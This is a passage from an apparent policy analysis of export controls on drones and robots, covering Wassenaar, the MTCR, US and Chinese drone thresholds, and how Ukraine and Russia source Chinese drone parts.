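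Defenders of the amended control say that it now works as intended, covering the vendor's attack platform but not ordinary reporting and repair. They can also point to Italy, which in 2016 used power it had gained from a listing to revoke the general export licence of Hacking Team, a Milan company that sold spyware to police forces and governments. The company then had to seek permission for individual sales outside the EU.

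There is better evidence that the amendment protected researchers than that the control has reduced spyware. A government can approve exports that require a licence. Israel is not a member of Wassenaar but largely follows its lists, and its defence ministry licensed exports by NSO Group, the maker of the Pegasus spyware.

What robot software does is usually a poor guide to its purpose. The description "software that enables a robot to detect, follow and approach a person" fits software for a weapon, a rescue robot or a camera drone filming a skier. Adding technical detail to the description may not separate these uses, because following people more reliably through smoke and rubble also makes a rescue robot better.

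When the Wassenaar states revised the control on intrusion software in 2017, they left the definition largely alone. They exempted activities they wanted to protect and focused the control on the tools an operator uses to run an attack. A comparable robot control might exempt safety testing and fault reporting, and cover software for directing armed machines but not software for balance. It would still leave out the general-purpose programs that an army can adapt for itself.

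Correcting the text took four years, even though the states broadly agreed on what they wanted to catch. A badly worded robot entry could do harm for just as long.

### Robotics in the American notice of 2018

The United States made the most prominent official attempt to find new robotics items to control. A 2018 law required the government to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that were essential to national security and that existing controls did not cover. That November, BIS asked for public comment on fourteen fields, including robotics.

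Its six examples were micro-drones and micro-robotic systems, swarming technology, self-assembling robots, molecular robotics, "robot compliers" (a term with no settled meaning) and smart dust (networks of tiny wireless sensors). Artificial intelligence was a separate field, and its examples included computer vision and reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method developers use for most walking policies.

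BIS was asking how to define these technologies, not proposing a control list. Its notice nevertheless omitted legged robots, humanoids and robot joints, although companies had been demonstrating robot dogs for years. Most of its examples came from research laboratories, whereas the robots and drones that later mattered commercially and on the battlefield were mainly cheaper versions of machines that already existed.

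Swarming technology has the clearest military use of these examples, and it has the same problem as intrusion software. The methods that coordinate a drone light show also coordinate a group of attack drones. A control list entry would need to specify a further feature, such as the ability to divide up targets, to distinguish the two uses.

Where these fields did lead to controls, BIS first had to narrow them considerably. Under the broad heading of artificial intelligence, it created the temporary entry on satellite-image software, which covers only software with all four required features. By the end of 2025 it had produced no comparable entry for any of the six robotics examples. The 2018 law also directed the government to propose controls on any technology it identified to the relevant international groups, which for most robots means Wassenaar.

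### Consensus with Russia in the room

Wassenaar's members decide by consensus, as NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement* explains, so a single objection can stop a new entry. The group has grown from 33 states in 1996 to 42 now, according to Molnár's *General Debate Statement* (2026). It has also become more divided, and its members include both Russia and Ukraine. Russia can therefore block a control whose main purpose is to keep parts out of Russian drones.

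The lists still change. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) reports that members updated or clarified entries on lasers, imaging sensors and cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and paragliders, and ceramic composites. They also removed certain temperature sensors and underwater vision and light systems that they no longer consider militarily significant. The camera changes could affect what some robots carry, but the statement does not name robots among the updates.

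It is hard to say how much Russia has blocked, because the chair's statement covers only what members agreed. A robotics proposal could have failed without the public hearing of it. Adding an important new technology is a better test of the consensus rule than removing an obsolete sensor, which is an easy decision. Several governments have chosen to act outside the rule on new technologies.

Some governments coordinate export controls by agreeing on similar wording and then putting it into their national laws. In 2024 the United States, Britain, Japan and several EU countries introduced closely matching controls on items such as quantum computers and advanced chipmaking equipment. The American version includes a licence exception for exports to countries that have adopted equivalent controls, which gives other governments a commercial reason to adopt them.

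The EU and Britain have since built this approach into their main lists. *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the European Commission combined the 2025 decisions of the international groups with additional commitments that EU states had accepted within Wassenaar. The new items involve chipmaking, advanced computing and additive manufacturing. Britain followed with a similar package. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Notice to exporters 2026/24* (2026) separates changes agreed in the international groups from controls on chips, computing and materials under "wider international commitments", and does not mention robots.

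Even uncontroversial changes take time to reach exporters. Wassenaar's members held their plenary on 3 and 4 December 2025. The EU updated its list nine months later, and the British regulations were due to take effect on 1 December 2026, according to the sanctions blog Mr. Sanctions' copy of the updated official *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (2026). Members had scheduled their next plenary for that same month. A robot maker can release several new models and many software updates in the year before a decision becomes national law.

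Governments could use the parallel route for robots too, but it would probably achieve less than it has for chips, because China, the main supplier of humanoids, is not a member of Wassenaar. Even if all 42 members agreed on a perfect entry for robots, Chinese factories could still export the robots it covered under whatever rules Beijing chose.

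## How drone export rules set their thresholds

Governments have controlled drone exports by performance since 1987, longer than for any other kind of robot. The thresholds are mainly based on how far an aircraft can fly, how much it can carry, and how long it can stay in the air. China has recently added detailed limits on parts.

### Range and payload

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is an agreement among 35 supplier states that restricts exports of missiles and drones by range and payload. Seven governments founded it in 1987 to slow the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. They set the payload threshold at 500 kg because a simple nuclear warhead weighs about that much, and the range threshold at 300 km because a missile with that range could reach important targets in a small region.

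A missile or drone that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km falls into Category I. Members have agreed to a "strong presumption" of denying such exports, so governments should approve them only rarely. Drones that can fly 300 km with a smaller payload fall into Category II, along with some that can spray liquids. Governments judge Category II exports case by case.

A drone can carry a heavier payload over a shorter range by taking less fuel, so officials cannot classify it by its advertised payload and range alone. A drone advertised as carrying 300 kg for 1,000 km belongs in Category I if it could carry 500 kg for 300 km with less fuel.

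The founders of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) had missiles in mind, but their range and payload thresholds also cover large reusable drones. The American MQ-9 Reaper carries about 1,700 kg and can fly well over 1,000 km, so it falls in Category I. Several countries that could not buy armed American drones bought them from China, which is not a member of the MTCR.

In July 2020 the US government announced that it would treat some Category I drones as Category II if they could not fly faster than 800 km/h. The Reaper's top speed is about 480 km/h, while many cruise missiles fly faster than 800. In September 2025 the State Department went further and said it would review exports of large drones much as it does those of crewed military aircraft, which the MTCR does not cover. The Commerce Department followed in January 2026 with similar changes for civil drones, according to Sandler,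 Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls Eased on Civil Drones*.

Neither announcement changed the MTCR's text. Changing it would have required consensus among the members, which include Russia. Supporters of the reinterpretation argue that a slow aircraft that lands again is not a missile, and that refusing to sell it only helped Chinese manufacturers. Opponents reply that if one member can reclassify a drone because it wants to sell it, the others can too. Speed is also a poor guide to danger, because the Iranian-designed Shahed-136, a drone that flies into its target and explodes, cruises at only about 185 km/h.

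### Endurance and wind

Most civil drones are far too small for Category I. The dual-use entry that matters for them is 9A012, which uses endurance, the time a drone can stay in the air. The American version appears in an interim rule in the Federal Register (2026), the US government's official journal. In January 2026 the entry covered drones designed for controlled flight beyond the operator's unaided sight, if they met either of these conditions:

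- an endurance of at least 30 minutes but less than one hour, and a design that allows take-off and stable flight in gusts of 46.3 km/h (25 knots) or more;
- an endurance of one hour or more.

Exporters calculate endurance for standard air at sea level with no wind. The definition of endurance does not specify a load, although a drone can fly much longer empty than with a heavy camera or an explosive charge.

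BIS loosened this entry twice in 2026. The table shows the result for drones with a range under 300 km and no sensitive equipment on board.

| Endurance | Before 20 January 2026 | From 20 January | From 13 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 to 60 minutes, and able to handle the gusts | Licence needed, except for Australia, Canada and the UK | No licence for most Wassenaar states | No licence for most destinations |
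| 1 to 3 hours | Licence needed, with the same exceptions | No change | No licence for most destinations |
| 3 hours or more | Licence needed, with the same exceptions | No change | No change |

The January rule also opened a licence exception for some longer-range cargo drones and crop sprayers going to close partners. The exception excluded any drone that could carry 500 kg for 300 km, so the old missile limit still applied to those drones. BIS expected the January changes to reduce licence applications by only 30 a year.

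The August rule was much broader. *Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports* (Bureau of Industry and Security [BIS], 2026) removed the wind criterion and raised the threshold for national-security controls from 30 minutes to three hours. It also lifted those controls from certain drone parts, which BIS said provided no significant military or intelligence capability.

BIS kept the stricter controls on any drone carrying certain thermal cameras, lasers or navigation units, however short its endurance. Steptoe quotes the agency's concern about "inexpensive, low-endurance drones that have high-performance, easily-removable payloads". The general note on listed parts may not cover a camera that makes up only a small share of a machine's value. The new drone entry covers any drone with a listed camera on board, whatever the camera's share of the value.

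BIS also removed the national-security controls on software for drones with less than three hours' endurance and on the know-how for developing or producing them. As with the robot entries, the software control depends on the hardware control, so a navigation program developed for a drone with two hours' endurance became easier to export only because BIS changed the aircraft's endurance limit.

BIS replaced the list-based control by adding the drones and their software and technology to its military end-use and end-user rules. According to the law firm WSGR, sellers now have to check carefully for military customers in sales involving Burma, Cambodia, China, Iraq, Nicaragua or Venezuela. Russia is not in this group because broader sanctions already cover it.

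A drone built for soldiers falls under a different entry, 9A610. Steptoe reports BIS's guidance that a single added feature, even a minor one, can require a review under that entry if the maker added it for a military customer and would not include it in a civil model. An exporter could therefore sell a two-hour survey drone to most countries without a licence, but need a licence for nearly the same aircraft after making a small change for an army.

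### Is foreign availability a good enough reason?

BIS mainly argued that buyers could already get these drones elsewhere. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls for Drones Eased Again* reports that the agency wanted to shift its attention from widely available commercial capabilities to those that adversaries could use against the United States. The August rule was also part of an effort to build up American drone manufacturing and help it compete abroad, according to DLA Piper (2026).

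Chinese companies make most of the world's small drones, so refusing to license the export of an ordinary American camera quadcopter mostly changes whose drone the customer buys. This argument against requiring a licence is weaker for a fixed-wing aircraft near the new limit. A drone that flies at 100 km/h for 2 hours and 50 minutes covers about 283 km, just under the 300 km at which missile controls begin. Exporters can ship it to most countries without a licence if it has none of the cameras or navigation units that BIS still controls, even though it could fly one way to a target far behind a front line.

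BIS also published little evidence of availability. In the January rule, it asserts "broad foreign availability" for drones that fly for less than an hour, but does not name suppliers or estimate how many aircraft they could provide. GAO's auditors found a similar gap in the evidence when the government relaxed its computer controls in 1999. A few foreign models in a catalogue would not meet the legal test for foreign availability.

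China is the obvious alternative supplier, but its drones are available only while Beijing allows their export. China announced new export limits two months after the American rule. Its simplified procedure for many mid-range drones should keep them fairly easy to buy, so BIS's foreign-availability argument probably still holds for now. But a finding that depends on one country's licensing policy needs regular review.

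### China's controls from 2023 to August 2026

China began controlling drone exports in 2002 and widened the controls in stages. In July 2023 it issued two announcements, both in force from 1 September. China's Ministry of Commerce's *关于对无人机相关物项实施出口管制的公告* (2023), the announcement on parts, required licences for the following items:

- engines with a maximum continuous power above 16 kW;
- certain infrared cameras, imaging radars and lasers for marking targets;
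- radios with a line-of-sight range above 50 km, or able to control more than ten aircraft from one station;
- some anti-drone jammers and lasers.

The rules covered engines, sensors and radios only if they were specifically for drones that met conditions set in 2015. For those drones, the rules covered any infrared camera that worked at wavelengths between 780 and 30,000 nanometres, which is essentially every infrared camera.

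The second announcement controlled some consumer drones for up to two years. 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务简讯* (2023), a bulletin from Shenzhen's trade promotion centre, lists the features that made a drone subject to the control, including a mechanism for dropping objects, a thermal camera sensitive to temperature differences smaller than 0.04°C, and the ability to carry payloads the maker had not certified. These features are closer to how soldiers were using consumer drones than range or endurance would have been. But a buyer may be able to add a dropping mechanism after the sale, so a control on drones sold with one would not stop much.

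The same announcement banned the export of all other civil drones for military purposes. This went further than China's ordinary end-use control. For unlisted goods, that control covered weapons of mass destruction and terrorism but not conventional military use, according to *中国商務部によるドローン及びその関連品目の輸出規制について* (2023) by the Japanese trade-security body CISTEC.

In September 2024 China dropped its temporary controls on consumer drones and relied more on the end-use ban. Xinhua's *China's commerce ministry adjusts UAV export controls* (2024) reports that the ministry revised the standards for infrared cameras and targeting lasers and added high-precision inertial units, which track a drone's movement without satellite signals, to the controls. According to a translation in WorldECR (2024), an exporter must not ship an unlisted drone that it "knows or should know" will be used for military purposes.

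CSIS's *Why China's UAV Supply Chain Restrictions Weaken Ukraine's Negotiating Power* describes the 2024 change as restricting flight controllers, carbon frames and motors, but Xinhua's summary of the announcement mentions none of these. Suppliers may have refused orders for unlisted parts, which a drone maker in Kyiv could mistake for a formal restriction.

On 5 August 2026 China announced stricter controls on drone-related exports to the United States. 张 (2026), in *China strengthens export controls on drone-related dual-use items to US*, reports that officials would strictly examine every export of listed drones, key parts and related technology case by case, without simplified procedures. The measure made it harder for American buyers to get items that already needed a licence, without adding any items to the list.

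### The Chinese rules in force since 18 November 2026

The most detailed of these rules are in Announcement No. 49, China's Ministry of Commerce's *公布优化调整无人机相关物项出口管制措施的决定* (2026). For whole aircraft flown beyond the operator's natural sight, China now requires a licence if the drone can fly for at least three hours, the same threshold as in the United States. Unlike the United States, China also kept the wind criterion, so a drone that can fly for between 30 minutes and three hours needs a licence if it can take off and fly steadily in gusts of 46.3 km/h.

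Exporters of drones in this middle group can use a simplified procedure, in which they register the quantity, final user and other details before each shipment and receive an export certificate. Chen (2026), in *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance*, quotes the magazine editor Wang Yanan, who says such drones have become common in farming and power-line inspection and that treating them differently avoids restricting normal trade.

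A separate Chinese entry covers drones that have a range of at least 300 km or a spraying system that holds more than 80 litres. The American entry based on the MTCR starts at 20 litres, so China's limit allows much larger crop sprayers.

The limits on parts are more unusual. The table compares them with the parts of a typical FPV drone.

| Part | Chinese control | Typical FPV part |
|---|---|---|
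| Engine | Above 16 kW, or a turbojet with at least 400 newtons of thrust | None |
| Electric motor | At least 48 V, 3 kW and 3 kW per kg, and no faster than 3,000 rpm | About 25 V, around 1 kW, tens of thousands of rpm |
| Speed controller | Made for a listed motor, at least 48 V and 3 kW | About 25 V, lower power |
| Propeller | Carbon-fibre composite, at least 762 mm from centre to tip in one common design, or variable pitch | Usually plastic, about 65 to 130 mm from centre to tip |
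| Radio | Made for a listed drone, and either at least 1 watt of radiated power or control of more than ten aircraft | Sometimes over 1 watt, but not made for a listed drone |
| Autopilot | Specially designed for drones, with no performance threshold | Flight controller, which may or may not count |

China's export restriction on drone motors covers only those that meet all four conditions, which describe a large motor that turns a big propeller slowly, as on a drone that lifts heavy loads. It doesn't cover the motors in FPV drones, the most numerous military drones, because they don't meet the voltage, power and speed conditions.

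The autopilot entry, by contrast, sets no minimum range, accuracy or price, so it could cover very cheap flight-controller boards. A board that only keeps the aircraft level while a pilot steers is arguably not an autopilot. But many boards can also hold a position or fly home by themselves, and an exporter would find it harder to argue that those are exempt.

The radio limit used to be a range of 50 km and is now a radiated power of 30 dBm (1 watt). Power is a better threshold because a laboratory can measure it directly, whereas range depends on antenna height, terrain and interference.

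Some of the engine controls are older than recent coverage suggests. The Moscow Times' *China Tightens Export Controls on Drone Parts Used by Russia* (2026) reports that Russia uses some of the covered engines in its Shahed drones. A standard Shahed piston engine produces about 37 kW, which is above the 16 kW limit set in 2023. The turbojet limit is more significant, because engineers rate jets by thrust and it was not obvious how to apply a limit in kilowatts to them.

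The announcement also covers software specially designed for listed drones, along with know-how for flight control, coordinating swarms, matching terrain to a stored map and resisting satellite jamming. One technology entry concerns robots on the ground. It applies to methods for controlling unmanned ground vehicles jointly by human and machine, over difficult terrain and with poor communications, if they meet all five of these conditions:

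- compressing images by at least 75% according to their meaning;
- rebuilding an image within 150 milliseconds;
- correctly interpreting at least 70% of task sequences on the vehicle's own computer;
- responding to ordinary language within one second;
- completing at least 95% of tasks in unknown environments.

This entry is a rare attempt to put a performance threshold on robot intelligence. The threshold is hard to measure because a success rate, unlike the voltage printed on a motor's label, depends on which tasks and environments the tester picks. The same system might complete 97% of tasks in a car park and 60% in a ruined building. Unless officials specify a standard test, exporters will largely decide for themselves whether the entry applies.

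For goods, China partly addresses the problem of exporters who stay just below a limit. Exporters must declare the technical figures of any item that comes close to a threshold, or that meets the figures but is said to have a different use, and mark it as not controlled. Customs officers can question the declaration and hold the goods until they are satisfied. For example, they can still question an engine that the exporter describes as being for a light aircraft, without mentioning drones.

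### Four aircraft against the limits

The next table applies the limits to four aircraft, regardless of where their makers are based. The Mavic 3 is a consumer quadcopter from the Chinese company DJI, and the eBee X is a small fixed-wing aircraft for mapping. The figures for these two come from their makers. The FPV drone's figures are typical values, and the Shahed-136's are common public estimates.

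| Aircraft | Main figures | MTCR | US national-security licence since August | China since November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mavic 3 | 46 minutes, wind up to 43 km/h | Not covered | No | Just below the wind limit |
| FPV drone | 10 to 20 minutes, up to 20 km, 1 to 3 kg | Not covered | No | Endurance too short |
| eBee X | Up to 90 minutes, wind up to 46 km/h | Not covered | No, but needed one before August | Just below the wind limit |
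| Shahed-136 | Over 1,000 km, about 50 kg | Category II only | Yes, for a civil aircraft with these figures | Covered, for a civil aircraft with these figures |

The Shahed is a weapon, so countries would normally control it under their military lists. At 185 km/h it needs more than five hours to fly 1,000 km, so a civil drone with the same performance would exceed every endurance and range limit discussed here. The civil drone would still fall outside Category I, because its payload would be a tenth of what that category requires.

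The wind ratings of the Mavic and the eBee both fall just short of the limit, the eBee's by 0.3 km/h. The makers publish these ratings as safe operating limits, and the aircraft may well stay stable in stronger gusts. Companies can avoid a threshold based on such cautious ratings by rating their products slightly lower, so the United States had good reason to drop the wind test. China's declaration rule for products that fall just short of a threshold seems designed for this situation.

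The FPV drone falls so far outside all three sets of rules that no small adjustment would cover it. A limit of ten minutes and 1 kg would, but it would also cover a huge number of camera, farming and delivery drones.

### Weapons that depend on number

Range and payload limits apply to each aircraft separately. This made sense for nuclear missiles, since a single one could destroy a city, but cheap drones do their damage in large numbers.

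Suppose an army launches 1,000 attack drones with 50 kg warheads, and air defences stop 90% of them. The 100 that get through carry 5,000 kg of explosives in total, ten times the Category I payload threshold, although each drone carries only a tenth of that threshold. An army that uses 200,000 FPV drones a month, each carrying 1.5 kg, delivers up to 300 tonnes a month with drones that the MTCR does not cover.

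Among these rules, China's control on radios that can direct more than ten aircraft comes closest to limiting the number of drones. The control is useful against coordinated swarms, but most FPV drones have their own pilot, so an army can fly thousands of them without such a radio.

A government could instead require a licence when one buyer orders more than a set quantity, say 4,000 drone motors a month. Officials would need to add up orders across sellers and identify the final user, since a buyer can spread purchases over several importers. China's simplified procedure already collects the quantity and final user for each shipment of mid-range drones, but it does not cover FPV drones, whose flight times are too short to qualify.

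Controls on parts can also help officials limit how many weapons a buyer builds, if each weapon needs one distinctive part. A Shahed has one engine, well above 16 kW, so a licensing office that counts engines can get a good estimate of how many drones the buyer can build. An FPV drone has no such part. Its four motors are well below the Chinese limits, and racing pilots buy the same ones. The Ukrainian sanctions commissioner, Vladyslav Vlasiuk, welcomed the November rules, but *Китай обмежив експорт компонентів для дронів, зокрема реактивних двигунів, автопілотів та радіомодулів* (BlackSeaNews) reports that they leave out navigation modules, jam-resistant antennas, stabilised cameras and servos that Russia uses in its attack drones.

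## What happened when drones and drone parts were restricted

China makes most of the world's small drones and most of their parts, so it can restrict them far more effectively than the United States or the Wassenaar states can. Both armies in the war in Ukraine depend on those parts, which makes the war a test of whether export controls on hardware can keep an army short of cheap drones. Ukraine's drone output grew several hundredfold while China was tightening its rules, but Ukrainian manufacturers faced delays and sharp price rises, and they still have no good substitute for some parts.

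### Ukraine's output and its Chinese parts

Ukraine made an estimated 3,000 to 5,000 drones in 2022 and over 2.2 million in 2024, according to *Drones Win Battles, Components Win Wars*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI. It also gives a projection of 4.5 million for 2025. By then Ukrainian factories were making up to 200,000 FPV drones a month, and the government wanted 400,000. For 2026, Ukrainian officials have spoken of a target of more than seven million drones of all kinds.

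The 2022 figure exaggerates the growth in Ukraine's drone fleet because Ukrainian soldiers were flying mostly imported drones at the time. *Building the Arsenal*, a study by the Ukrainian defence research centre Snake Island Institute, puts that year's imports at 530,000 drones, 97% of them Chinese. It also lists the Chinese share of all drones Ukraine made or imported in 2022 as up to 99%, but its numbers work out to about 96%.

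Over the next two years Ukraine switched from buying finished drones to assembling its own, mostly from Chinese parts. Declared imports of drone parts rose from $17.6 million in 2023 to $135.5 million in 2024. China supplied nearly 90% of these imports by value at the start of 2024, but only about 38% by the first half of 2025. Kullab (2026), in *The not-so-secret vulnerability in Ukraine’s drone arsenal?*, reports a further fall to 28% in the first eight months of 2026.

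| Year | Drones made in Ukraine | Chinese share of declared part imports, by value |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 3,000 to 5,000 | No figure |
| 2024 | Over 2.2 million | Nearly 90% at the start of the year |
| 2025 | 4.5 million (projection) | About 38% in the first half |
| 2026 | Over 7 million (target) | 28% from January to August |

The real Chinese share is higher than 28%. Kullab notes that many parts recorded as coming from Poland or the Czech Republic were very likely made in China and sent through those countries. If a third of the imports recorded as non-Chinese in 2026 were made in China, the true share was 52%, and if two-thirds were, it was 76%.

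The customs figures also seem to leave out many parts. They come to about $62 per drone ($135.5 million for 2.2 million drones), but an FPV drone costs several hundred dollars, and in 2024 most of its expensive parts came from abroad. Motors, batteries and cameras probably enter Ukraine under more general customs headings. The Snake Island Institute counts imports of lithium-ion cells and packs separately. These rose from 6 million in 2021 to 56 million in 2024, although many will have gone into other products.

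Purchases from China can also grow even as China's share of imports falls. If total imports triple while the Chinese share drops from 90% to 38%, the value bought from China rises by more than a quarter. Of the 30 manufacturers the institute questioned in 2025, 29 were still importing from China.

### How the Snake Island Institute reached its figures

The institute did this study with the Ukrainian Council of Defence Industry, a trade body. Researchers questioned the 30 manufacturers directly instead of sending forms, so they could follow up on sensitive answers. They also held 13 hour-long interviews and collected customs records, market prices and technical reports. The import shares come from the customs records, and the figures on delays and supply problems come from the manufacturers.

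The sample is small, since Ukraine had more than 500 drone manufacturers by then, and each firm in it changes any percentage by 3.3 points. It does cover a useful range of products, with ten firms making FPV drones or bombers and nine making ground robots. Both the institute and the council want more support for Ukrainian industry, which gives them a reason to stress the danger of depending on China.

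The figures for individual parts come from a second study, *Components of Freedom*, by Savchii, Kostiuk and colleagues. The institute produced it with IRON, an association of more than 90 Ukrainian defence companies. The researchers interviewed 21 people in October and November 2025. Manufacturers estimated their own output and the size of the market, and the researchers warn that these estimates may be inaccurate.

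At least one of the study's figures can be checked, which is that Ukrainian companies supply 12% of the motors in Ukrainian drones. The largest of these companies, Motor-G, was making nearly 100,000 motors a month in 2025. Ukraine's 200,000 FPV drones a month need 800,000 motors, at four each, so Motor-G alone could supply about 12.5%. Counting other Ukrainian motor makers would raise that share and counting larger drones would lower it, but 12% looks about right.

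All these percentages describe what the industry calls the "first level" of localisation, meaning modules assembled in Ukraine (Супрун, 2025, *Americans Think These Are Cool Drones, But This Is China’s Industry*). A motor wound in Kyiv counts as Ukrainian even if its magnets came from China, and so does a thermal camera with a Chinese sensor and lens.

### Which parts Ukraine can make

| Part | Ukrainian share in late 2025 | Possible share within a year | What the Ukrainian version still needs from abroad |
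|---|---|---|---|
| Frames | 85% | 100% | Carbon fibre |
| Control receivers and transmitters | 70% | 100% | Chips, circuit boards |
| Analogue video transmitters | 55% | 100% | Chips, circuit boards |
| Flight and speed controllers | 25% | 75% | Circuit boards, transistors, chips |
| Thermal cameras | 14% | 90% | Sensors, lenses |
| Motors | 12% | 50% | Magnets, bearings |

Digital video links and ordinary daylight cameras are missing from the table because Ukraine makes almost none.

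Frames were the easiest part to replace. Making them requires no unusual machinery, and a local workshop can change the design the same day. Established makers of plastic and aluminium goods could add frames to their product lines. Similarly, Ukrainian workshops build the chassis and armour for ground robots, while the high-torque motors come from abroad.

Ukrainian companies might be able to assemble 90% of the thermal cameras within a year, but they would need the sensors. Andrii Taganskyi of the camera maker Odd Systems told Kullab that Ukraine needs about 4 million thermal sensors a year and that Europe makes about 600,000. Europe's entire output would cover only about 15% of Ukraine's need.

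Ukrainian firms assemble battery packs at prices close to those of imported packs, but the cells account for roughly 80% of the cost, and most of them are Chinese. Some manufacturers use South Korean or Taiwanese cells instead, so the firms depend on imports more than on China alone.

Some very cheap parts are hard to replace too. The Snake Island Institute points to the AT7456E, a chip that overlays speed, altitude and battery level on the pilot's video. Only Chinese factories make it, and the Western alternatives are more expensive and harder to fit. But it would do badly on the necessity test, because a pilot can still fly without the overlay, just less easily. A thermal sensor matters much more, at least for flying at night.

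### Delays, price rises and detours

Twelve of the 30 firms reported delays in deliveries from China, and seven reported problems with customs or logistics. Chinese controls probably caused much of this, but not all of it. One firm said it had almost no delays from China, but colleagues had told it that some factories made them wait behind large Russian orders. A Ukrainian company in that position is delayed by a competing buyer, and would be even if China had no drone controls.

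By February 2024, manufacturers were finding Chinese flight controllers very hard to get, and some parts had tripled in price. By mid-2025, Chinese suppliers were asking double or more for many items and blaming the cost and risk of export licences. The largest increase the institute gives is for a high-end infrared module, which rose from $400–500 to more than $1,500 in the American market, where new tariffs were also pushing prices up.

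The effect on complete consumer drones was smaller. After DJI stopped selling directly to Russia and Ukraine in April 2022, the price of a Mavic 3 in Ukraine rose about 12%, from about $2,600 to $2,900, and Ukrainian volunteers kept buying the model.

Some accounts of China's September 2024 rules include motors, although the official summary does not. Limits on parcel post may explain the difference. The institute reports that the change limited postal shipments of motors, cameras and radio modules, so a workshop that ordered motors by post would have faced a new restriction whether or not motors were on a control list.

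Ukrainian firms responded by buying through intermediaries in countries such as Poland, Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates. Oleksii Babenko, who runs the drone maker Vyriy, estimates that this adds only 1–2% to the price, and says the extra time is the bigger problem. His estimate is consistent with the much larger price rises for some parts, because an intermediary adds little to the price when a factory has motors to sell but can't do much when the factory has sold out.

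Western export controls, meant to keep military technology away from hostile states, at first added to Ukraine's reliance on Chinese parts. In 2022 Ukrainian firms had to wait for licences to buy American or European optics, navigation equipment or encrypted radios, while Chinese suppliers could ship from stock. The US State Department promised to give Ukrainian cases priority but did not guarantee a review shorter than the usual 40 to 45 days.

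A complete break with China would still be very expensive. Oleksandr Yakovenko, the founder of the drone maker TAF Industries, told Kullab that using only Western alternatives could raise costs by up to 60% and cut production by a similar amount. On a fixed budget, a 60% price rise would cut the number of drones by only 37.5% (1 − 1/1.6), so the rest of the loss would have to come from parts that Western factories cannot supply in time. Ukraine has not attempted a complete switch.

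A restriction can work much faster when it targets one company without warning. In October 2024, China sanctioned Skydio, the largest American drone maker, which relied on a single Chinese supplier for its batteries. Skydio had no time to build up stocks and had to ration batteries to its customers, including the US military. Ukraine's hundreds of small manufacturers could buy through each other, volunteers and intermediaries, so there was no single supply route to block.

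### The EU's exception for Chinese parts

In 2026 European governments had to decide how much to pay to keep Chinese parts out of Ukrainian drones. The EU had agreed to lend Ukraine €90 billion for 2026 and 2027, including €60 billion for defence. The loan's rules allowed no more than 35% of the cost of a product's components to come from outside the EU, Ukraine and a few associated countries. A drone with €400 of components could therefore contain up to €140 of Chinese parts.

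Ukraine asked for an exception for drones, and the European Commission approved it on 1 April. According to the Commission's *Ukraine Support Loan*, the exception applied to a first tranche of around €6 billion for drones, and the Commission paid out the first €3.9 billion on 30 June.

The Commission's published account does not mention China, and the list of products is classified. But a Commission representative quoted in Agence Europe's *First funds linked to defence pillar of loan to Ukraine* said that Ukraine buys some components from third countries, including China, and that this was why the Europeans had to vote on the exception. An EU source cited in Ukrinform's *First tranche of European defense loan for Ukraine to total EUR 6B* said that the items in question were Chinese-made drone components. Euromaidan Press' *Brussels let Ukraine spend EU defense funds on Chinese drone components*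 relays a similar account from the Financial Times, based on two people familiar with the decision.

The European Commission approved a second exception in July. Under its *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/1793* (2026), Ukraine had to show that no equivalent product met the 35% rule, or that none was available at the required scale and speed. This condition is very close to the replacement test. The Commission's experts gave their advice on the day it consulted them, which suggests they did not find the question difficult.

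The 35% rule is a condition on spending, not an export control, but it shows how hard the parts are to replace. The EU had the money, the political will and a strong reason to avoid Chinese suppliers, and it still concluded that insisting on European parts would leave Ukraine short of drones. The same Commission representative thought, however, that the EU might have the capacity to make some of the drones in the second package.

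### Russia's supplies

Russia depends on Chinese parts even more than Ukraine does, because Western sanctions have closed off most of its other suppliers. When Ukrainian intelligence took apart a Shahed-136 from autumn 2022, it traced 40 of 52 components to American companies. The later, Russian-built versions still contain Western chips (see the section on chips), but investigators have found more and more Chinese parts in them, including engines and jam-resistant antennas. The sanctions changed where Russia bought parts but did not stop production. By Ukrainian air force counts, Russia launched roughly 11,000 long-range attack drones and decoys in 2024 and more than 50,000 in 2025.

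The Snake Island Institute cites reports that in 2023 and 2024 Chinese companies sent at least $67 million worth of parts and materials to Russian drone makers already under sanctions. About $14.5 million of this went to companies involved in making Shahed-type drones at Alabuga, an industrial zone in central Russia. The shipments included engines, microchips, lenses and carbon fibre. These totals include only deals that investigators could trace to sanctioned companies, so the real trade was probably much larger.

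A controlled part can still reach a drone factory if it is shipped under a false description. Russia's Garpiya, a long-range attack drone similar to the Shahed, uses a Chinese copy of a German piston engine. The engine is powerful enough to have needed a Chinese export licence since September 2023, and the United States sanctioned its Chinese manufacturer in October 2024. In July 2025 Reuters reported that the same model was still reaching the Garpiya factory through another Chinese company, with papers that described the engines as industrial refrigeration units. The factory had a contract for more than 6,000 Garpiyas in 2025, up from 2,000 the year before.

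Customs officers could have counted these engines by opening the crates, but only if the Chinese government had wanted them to.

Russian buyers also got around the limits on parts by buying factories and production lines. Yakovenko says he was negotiating for the entire output of a Chinese plant that made about 100,000 motors a month when Russians bought the plant. Babenko says a Chinese supplier told him he could suddenly order motors with almost no wait, because its large Russian customer had bought production lines and moved them to Russia. These are only two businessmen's accounts, but they point to a gap in the controls. A licence requirement for motors does not stop a buyer who owns the machines that make them, so a government that wants to control motors also has to consider the winding and testing equipment.

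Fibre-optic cable is probably the hardest of these supplies to control. Some FPV drones now unroll a hair-thin glass fibre as they fly. It carries the pilot's commands and the video, so radio jammers have no effect on these drones. Russia's main fibre plant, in Saransk, stopped production after Ukrainian drones hit it in spring 2025, and Russia turned to China. According to Chinese customs data reported by the Washington Post, China exported about 528,000 km of fibre-optic cable to Russia in August 2025 and little more than 100 km to Ukraine. Ukraine probably gets much of its fibre through other countries.

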